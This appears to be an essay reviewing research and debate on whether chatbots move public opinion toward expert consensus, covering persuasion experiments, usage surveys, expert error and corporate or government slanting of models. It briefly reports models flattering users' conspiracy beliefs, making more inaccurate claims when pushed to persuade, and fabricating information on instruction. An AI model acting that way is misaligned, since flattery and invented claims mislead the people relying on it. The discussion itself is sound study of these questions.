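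The experiments also give mixed evidence on whether users prefer sycophantic models. In the first two, people rated the model that promoted their conspiracy theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that challenged it, which suggests a company could please users by agreeing with them. But when the researchers pooled all four experiments and counted only conversations in which the model followed its instructions, people gave higher overall ratings to models that argued against the conspiracy. Companies may therefore gain less from flattery than the first two experiments imply.

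### Political opinions

Conversations with language models can also change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, in which 19 models tried to persuade people of particular positions on 707 political issues. The average condition moved opinion by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale relative to a control group. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people still showed between 36 and 42 per cent of the initial effect. These effects are large for conversations that lasted nine minutes on average, and they count against Williams's 2024 claim that persuasion is very hard.

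These findings fit Williams's later emphasis on answering people's questions in detail. A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. The best strategy was to give people many facts and a lot of evidence, while tailoring arguments to personal information added less than one point. It is less clear that people listen because a chatbot poses no threat to their status, since Boissin and colleagues, whom Costello and colleagues cite, found that conversations with LLMs reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when people think they are talking to a human.

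Hackenburg and colleagues also found a trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy. Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate. But when the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to focus on information, only 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 per cent under other instructions. They estimated that a design combining the most persuasive features would produce a shift of 15.9 points, with almost 30 per cent of claims inaccurate. The false claims may not have caused the persuasion, since one model explicitly told to fabricate information made more of them but did not become significantly more persuasive. Models probably make more false claims simply because they make more claims overall.

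This could weaken the influence that Williams predicts, because a company that trains its model to be careful may make it less persuasive. The conspiracy experiments suggest that this loss is small when good evidence supports the model's position, since GPT-4o argued against conspiracy theories almost as effectively when it had to be accurate. But many of the British issues involved values or priorities, on which accurate evidence can support more than one position.

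Researchers have reached different results on whether chatbots are more persuasive than ordinary campaigning. According to XYZ's *When chatbots become political advisers*, Hause Lin and colleagues studied voters in the United States, Canada and Poland before elections and found chatbots about four times as persuasive as traditional campaign videos. Models that supported right-wing candidates also made more false claims than those that supported centrists. But *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports an experiment with 5,267 people in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no more persuasive than 30- to 60-second human campaign videos on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. Both findings could be right, because Lin's team studied elections and the other experiment was about policies.

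In all these experiments, the researchers had participants talk to a chatbot and told the chatbot which side to take. Williams's thesis is about people who start conversations themselves, with chatbots that haven't been told to persuade them. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people will keep up long, demanding political discussions with AI outside a survey.

### How many people ask

About half of American adults use chatbots, and about a quarter use them every day, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), which reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 people in February 2026. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share of adults who use chatbots as 49 per cent, up from 33 per cent in 2024. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) cites Pew's finding that 42 per cent of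 adults use chatbots to search for information, the most common use. Only 13 per cent use them to get news.

Even that 13 per cent may include many occasional users. When Pew Research Center asked about frequency in August 2025, 2 per cent of adults said they often got news from chatbots, 7 per cent said sometimes, and 75 per cent said never. Someone who never uses a chatbot for news may still ask one about a vaccine or a conspiracy theory, so the news figures probably understate how often people have the conversations that matter for Williams's argument. But most searches for information have nothing to do with public controversies.

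Roughly three-quarters of Americans aged 65 and over never use chatbots, and most non-users of any age do not expect to start within a year. The age group in which polarisation had risen most by 2016 therefore makes little use of chatbots at present.

More people encounter LLMs through search engines. Six in ten adults say they read the AI summaries that appear above search results. In NPR's test, these summaries debunked falsehoods less often than chatbots did and left them unchallenged more often than ordinary search links did. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half. Unlike a chatbot, a short summary also can't respond to a reader's further doubts.

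A rough calculation shows what an effect "at the margin" could amount to. It is purely illustrative. Take one contested claim on which experts agree, and multiply the share of adults who use chatbots to search for information, the share of those users who discuss this claim with a chatbot in a given year, and the lasting change in belief per conversation. The first number is 42 per cent. The second is a guess, say 10 per cent. For the third, about 40 per cent of Hackenburg's 9.4 points gives 3.8 points. Then:

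0.42 × 0.10 × 3.8 ≈ 0.16 points

Average belief across the adult population would move by about a sixth of a point on a 100-point scale. If 2 per cent of users asked, the change would be 0.03 points. If half of them asked and the full 9.4-point shift lasted, it would be about 2 points. These figures assume that every answer moves people towards the experts' view. If one answer in four moved people equally far the other way, the net effect would be halved.

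The average effect can be small even if a few people change much more. Under the same assumptions, of 1,000 people who believe a conspiracy theory, 420 use chatbots to look things up and 42 ask about the theory. If a quarter of those 42 stopped believing it, as in the 2024 experiment, that would be about ten people. That estimate is probably too high, since committed believers may be less likely to ask. The effects might add up as people ask about many claims over many years. But in the experiments by Costello and colleagues, frequent users of AI were harder to persuade, so later conversations may have less effect than the first.

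## Whether more expert influence would be good for democracy

Philosophers who debate epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, tend to see public deliberation as democratic and expert domination as a danger to democracy. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* argues that this debate overlooks the democratic value of expertise. Voters can hardly judge a government's record on crime, for example, without accurate crime figures. If LLMs do move public opinion towards experts, even slightly, the shift could therefore help a democracy, provided that the experts are usually right and nobody distorts what the models pass on. Williams does not take the experts' reliability for granted, and his critics distrust the models' owners.

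### Expert error and epistemic diversity

According to Hvylya, Williams writes that expert opinion is "often biased and wrong" and that LLMs "might reduce epistemic diversity in broader society". Epistemic diversity is the variety of views and methods of inquiry in a society. It matters because people with different outlooks notice different mistakes.

*How to Confront Highbrow Misinformation*, Williams's essay for the magazine Persuasion, gives several examples of expert error. One concerns British "grooming gangs", groups of men who sexually exploited children. In 2020 the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, reported that the ethnicity of such offenders was in line with that of the general population, and mainstream media repeated the claim. Williams believed it, partly because some prominent people who disputed it struck him as unreliable and racist. Louise Casey, who later reviewed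 the subject for the government, found that the data did not support the claim. In two-thirds of cases, nobody had recorded the perpetrators' ethnicity. In three areas with better records, the suspects included disproportionate numbers of men from Asian backgrounds.

Academics and journalists often catch each other's mistakes because their biases differ. Williams argues that this breaks down when nearly everyone in an institution has the same bias. He thinks it has broken down in many institutions that produce knowledge, as highly educated people have become more culturally progressive.

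LLMs could pass such errors on to the public. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans compare the models with prices, election results and gross domestic product, which condense what many people know or want into something simple enough to use. Such summaries are "lossy": they leave things out, and nobody can reconstruct the original from them. Central banks, for instance, reduced the financial economy to a few variables. Before the 2008 crisis, inflation looked healthy while dangerous debts built up elsewhere. Similarly, someone who asked a chatbot about grooming gangs in 2023 might well have got the Home Office's conclusion, with no sign that most of the records were blank.

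When most people consult similar models, a shared error also becomes harder to notice. If five councillors answer a yes-or-no question, and each is independently wrong 20 per cent of the time, the majority will be wrong about 6 per cent of the time. All five will be wrong only about once in 3,000 questions, so when the majority errs there is nearly always a dissenter who can make the others look again. If all five instead ask the same chatbot, which is wrong 10 per cent of the time, and believe its answer, each councillor becomes more accurate. But the majority is then wrong 10 per cent of the time, with no dissenter to prompt a second look.

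The example exaggerates the danger, since people who read the same newspaper already make the same mistakes, and models do not always agree. Still, The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* notes that the leading AI companies train on similar text and hire from the same few thousand researchers. *A Theory of Information, Variation* (2025) also describes a growing body of research finding that LLMs make people's work more alike in academic writing, professional communication, creative ideas and visual art. That research is only indirect evidence about what people believe, because it concerns what they produce.

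Critics with different politics share the worry. Williams's examples are all errors that favoured progressive views, whereas Ramsoomair (2025), in *Pressing Matters*, is concerned about underrepresented groups. Ramsoomair argues that LLMs reduce "epistemic friction", the philosopher José Medina's term for the clash of perspectives that people need in order to challenge a prevailing view. The worry also has a precedent. The American television networks that Matthews uses as his example of convergence also helped the government wage a war "in the name of lies", as Vox points out.

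Williams has responded to the problem of expert error, although he was writing about institutions and had not yet applied the idea to LLMs. In the Persuasion essay, he points out that people inside establishment institutions exposed almost all the errors he lists. When Elon Musk took up the issue of grooming gangs, nearly all the real evidence he cited came from official reports and professional journalists. Williams concludes that the institutions need reform, including more ideological diversity, and that abandoning them would leave people with much worse sources.

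This reply is a better defense of expertise than of LLMs. A chatbot can tell millions of people what Casey found, but someone first had to doubt what everyone else was repeating and examine the police data. Williams could rightly add that models are also trained on what dissenters wrote, so a user can ask for the best case against the consensus, but users have to suspect there is a case worth hearing. *AI and the Future of Finding Information* (2026), a podcast episode, contrasts the 40,000 results a search engine returns for Thomas Jefferson with the single authoritative answer from a chatbot.

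### Control by companies and governments

Roper trusts AI companies even less than he trusts the old media owners. He argues that without open models and decentralised infrastructure, people have to use LLMs that a few gatekeepers control. He says the companies' talk of democratising technology "rings hollow" while they own it. ChatGPT alone has roughly 900 million weekly users, according to The Argument, and only the largest companies and states can afford the computing power for a frontier model.

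Williams again answers that slanting a model is bad business, according to AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus*. Musk's attempts to change Grok are a useful test. In the update that led to the "MechaHitler" episode, his company xAI told the chatbot to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased. xAI had to withdraw many of the changes. One later analysis still rated Grok 4 as slightly further left than Claude. The Argument attributes this to the training text, which leans liberal and which later adjustments cannot easily override.

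This supports Williams, but the New York Times found that Grok's answers had moved to the right on government and the economy, though they still leaned left on social questions. This fits Burn-Murdoch's simulation, in which Grok pulled users towards the centre-right. Musk's company therefore seems to have got part of what he wanted, on the subjects where users were least likely to notice. A slightly different answer about the effects of a tax cut doesn't make headlines the way praise for Hitler does. The case suggests that commercial pressure prevents gross distortion but does much less to prevent subtle distortion.

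Commercial pressure can even encourage slanted answers when the customer is a government. In 2025 the White House issued an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which warns that ideological biases in models can distort their output. Reducing political bias is a reasonable aim, but a company that wants federal contracts has a financial reason to adopt the administration's idea of what counts as bias. Where a government can shut a company down, as in China, the company has even less freedom to put accuracy first.

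Williams could reply more convincingly that outsiders can inspect a chatbot more easily than a social media feed. Anyone can put the same questions to every model and publish the answers, as the New York Times did. In *What happens when we start asking AI instead of each other?*, Findlay (2026) calls for such audits to find out what each model "knows" before machines become the uncontested arbiters of truth.

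However, auditors would need some way to tell which answers are right. *Who Checks the Fact Checkers* describes this difficulty for computer scientists who build systems to detect misinformation. To know that a system works, they must already know which claims are false, and relying on the system to tell them would be circular. An auditor can check an answer about vaccines against large trials, but Williams himself thinks it is a political question which facts an answer about immigration should include.

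Somebody has to make such choices. In *The Hardest Part Is Always People*, González-Bailón (2026) argues that good design alone cannot make information systems serve collective goals, and that societies have to assert authority over how the systems' priorities are set. Doing so would address Roper's complaint about private owners, but it would give governments more opportunity to slant the answers. It would be safer to have several competing owners and let outsiders test all their models than to trust either companies or governments alone.

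### Whether chatbots can restore trust

People who distrust experts may also distrust a chatbot that repeats them. Williams's best explanation is in *Status, class, and the crisis of expertise* (2025), which (Roughly) Daily's *Status is welcome, agreeable, pleasant, & hard to obtain in the world* quotes at length. He compares some populists with Captain Snegiryov, a poor man in a Dostoevsky novel who tramples on money he badly needs because accepting it would humiliate him. On this account, they refuse "epistemic charity", a gift of knowledge, from people they will not accept as their superiors, even if they don't doubt that the experts know more.

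Williams thinks this would explain why people so often reject experts angrily and publicly, why many populists would rather destroy universities than reform them, and why some take pride in trusting their gut. If he is right, chatbots have an advantage, because people can learn from a machine without admitting that a professor is a better person. Williams gives this reply when he says that LLMs deliver expert opinion without "status threats".

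But some distrust has little to do with pride. The philosopher Hugh Desmond argues that people of low status are vulnerable to collective decisions and can justifiably distrust high-status experts if they are not confident that the experts have their interests at heart. Evidence and displays of competence may not remove this "status distrust". A factory worker who hears from an economist that free trade makes the country richer may accept the figures and still suspect that economists would care more about factory closures if they worked in factories. Explaining the same figures more politely does not address that suspicion.

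A chatbot is not a neutral third party, even though it is not an economist and has no job at stake. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* describes LLMs as creating social relations between users and the people who wrote the texts in the training data. A worker who believes a chatbot about trade is still relying on economists, but without seeing them. The White House order on "woke AI" also suggests that some conservatives already see chatbots as belonging to the other political side.

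Williams accepts that experts deserved to lose some of this trust. In the Persuasion essay, he recalls the psychologist Jordan Peterson explaining on British television that the widely reported gender pay gap is an average and does not compare men and women in the same job with the same experience and hours. Many people Williams spoke to, especially men, felt that politicians and the media had lied to them. A chatbot that explained the figure properly might have spared them the shock, but one that repeated the slogan about equal pay for equal work would have misled them too.

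His own account therefore implies that a better messenger cannot replace better institutions. He writes that "you cannot fact-check your way out of status competition", and that institutions dominated by one class and one political tribe will face a backlash however competent they are. A private conversation with a chatbot also does not give people a community that cuts across political lines, and he says in his Nautilus interview that people who belong to such communities become less inclined to defend their group's beliefs.

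It also doesn't give experts much reason to listen. Crooked Timber's *Have people really had enough of experts?* (2025) discusses a "partnership model", in which experts and society have mutual responsibilities, and concedes that it is hard to translate between scientific inquiry and everyday experience. Suppose that many patients tell a chatbot about a side effect that doctors have overlooked. The chatbot may reassure each of them with the current evidence, and unless somebody collects the complaints, researchers will never learn that the evidence is incomplete. *AI and Democratic Publics* makes a related point about politics, urging scholars to study how AI affects lasting democratic publics and the feedback loops they depend on. Much existing work has instead concentrated on improving deliberation.

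Public distrust puts pressure on institutions to improve. A further risk is that chatbots could relieve some of that pressure before the institutions have changed, by making people accept expert opinion more readily.

### Page's argument that AI weakens experts

The economist Lionel Page expects AI to reduce the power of experts, which looks like the opposite of Williams's thesis. In *Power to the laypeople!*, Page (2026) borrows the economic idea of market power. A company has market power when it can partly escape competition, for instance because customers cannot easily compare its products with others. He argues that experts have "intellectual market power" when their audience cannot easily assess what they say, so they can gain attention, status and influence from claims that do not deserve them.

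His example is Didier Raoult, the French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a treatment for COVID-19 early in the pandemic. Raoult's first study did not assign treatment at random, and its final analysis left out several treated patients who had done badly. His second study followed 80 treated patients and had no control group. Raoult nevertheless used his standing to dismiss critics, and in a television debate in June 2026 he was still telling them that he was a doctor and a scientist. Most viewers could not check his claims. Page asked ChatGPT whether to take the drug and got a clear answer in plain English that did not take Raoult's title into account.

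The two arguments are compatible in a case like this, because Page writes about the authority of an individual expert and Williams about the influence of expert opinion as a whole. When someone reads in a chatbot's answer that hydroxychloroquine does not work, Raoult loses influence and the researchers who ran better trials gain it. Williams could therefore reply that laypeople are using a model to check one expert against many others, rather than checking experts by themselves.

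Following the evidence and following expert consensus conflict when most experts, or the organisations that speak for them, are overconfident. Williams says he used to assume there was good medical evidence for puberty blockers and hormone treatment for young teenagers, because professional organisations and journalists he trusted gave that impression. He was surprised when the Cass Review, a British inquiry, judged much of the evidence to be very weak. If Page is right, a good chatbot asked beforehand would have described the weaknesses of the studies, but if Williams is right that models lean towards expert consensus, it would more likely have repeated what the professional organisations said. Researchers could test this by giving models studies whose results do not support the official summary, and seeing whether the models follow the studies or the summary.

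Page's example is inconclusive because he asked his question in 2026, after large trials and the retraction of Raoult's first paper. In March 2020, a chatbot could have pointed out that the study was small and badly designed, but users could not have learned from it whether the drug worked, because nobody knew. Page also concedes that LLMs often lean left on economics and culture, partly because educated professionals wrote so much of their training text. A model might then be better at exposing Raoult, whose drug Donald Trump praised, than at exposing an expert whose errors please progressives. In that case, AI would reduce the market power of some experts much more than that of others.

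### How Williams weighs the balance

Williams does not claim to have answered all these objections. His argument, as AI Productivity summarises it, is that LLMs only have to be better than the realistic alternative, which he takes to be social media feeds. He complains that much criticism comes from "unreflective, omnicausal anti-AI sentiment" and calls LLMs "a powerful corrective" to social media, Hvylya reports.

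It is sensible to compare a technology with what people would otherwise use, which for LLMs is often not social media. In March 2025, Pew Research Center found that people were half as likely to click on a link when an AI summary appeared above their search results, and that they ended their browsing session 26 per cent of the time, compared with 16 per cent without a summary. A study from early 2026, which The Argument also cites, found that the summaries reduced clicks to other sites by 38 per cent. Those people would otherwise have visited websites, including news and medical sites, so an LLM may replace several decent sources with one.

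Williams has also warned against taking too much comfort from such comparisons. In the Persuasion essay, he agrees that mainstream institutions look good beside conspiracy theories and TikTok feeds, but objects when educated people use this to play down the institutions' failures. The same applies to LLMs, which could be much better than social media and still spread a serious error to more people than any newspaper could.

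His later writing adds a reason to care about views that are probably wrong. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, discusses the prediction that AI will soon surpass humans at almost everything and transform the world within years. He is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics, but he thinks none of their arguments is decisive. They therefore have to allow that the prediction might be right, and this "should weigh heavily on collective decision making". AI achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, and he recalls that in 2022 a group of forecasters with excellent records had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent.

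For chatbots, this means an accurate report of majority opinion may not be enough. Suppose a town council asks whether an old dam is safe, and nine out of ten engineers think it is. A chatbot that replies "engineers consider the dam safe" has described the consensus fairly. But if the tenth engineer expects the dam to fail, and repairs would cost far less than a flood, the council may have good reason to pay for the repairs. It can make that decision only if the answer includes the tenth engineer's view and the reasons for it.
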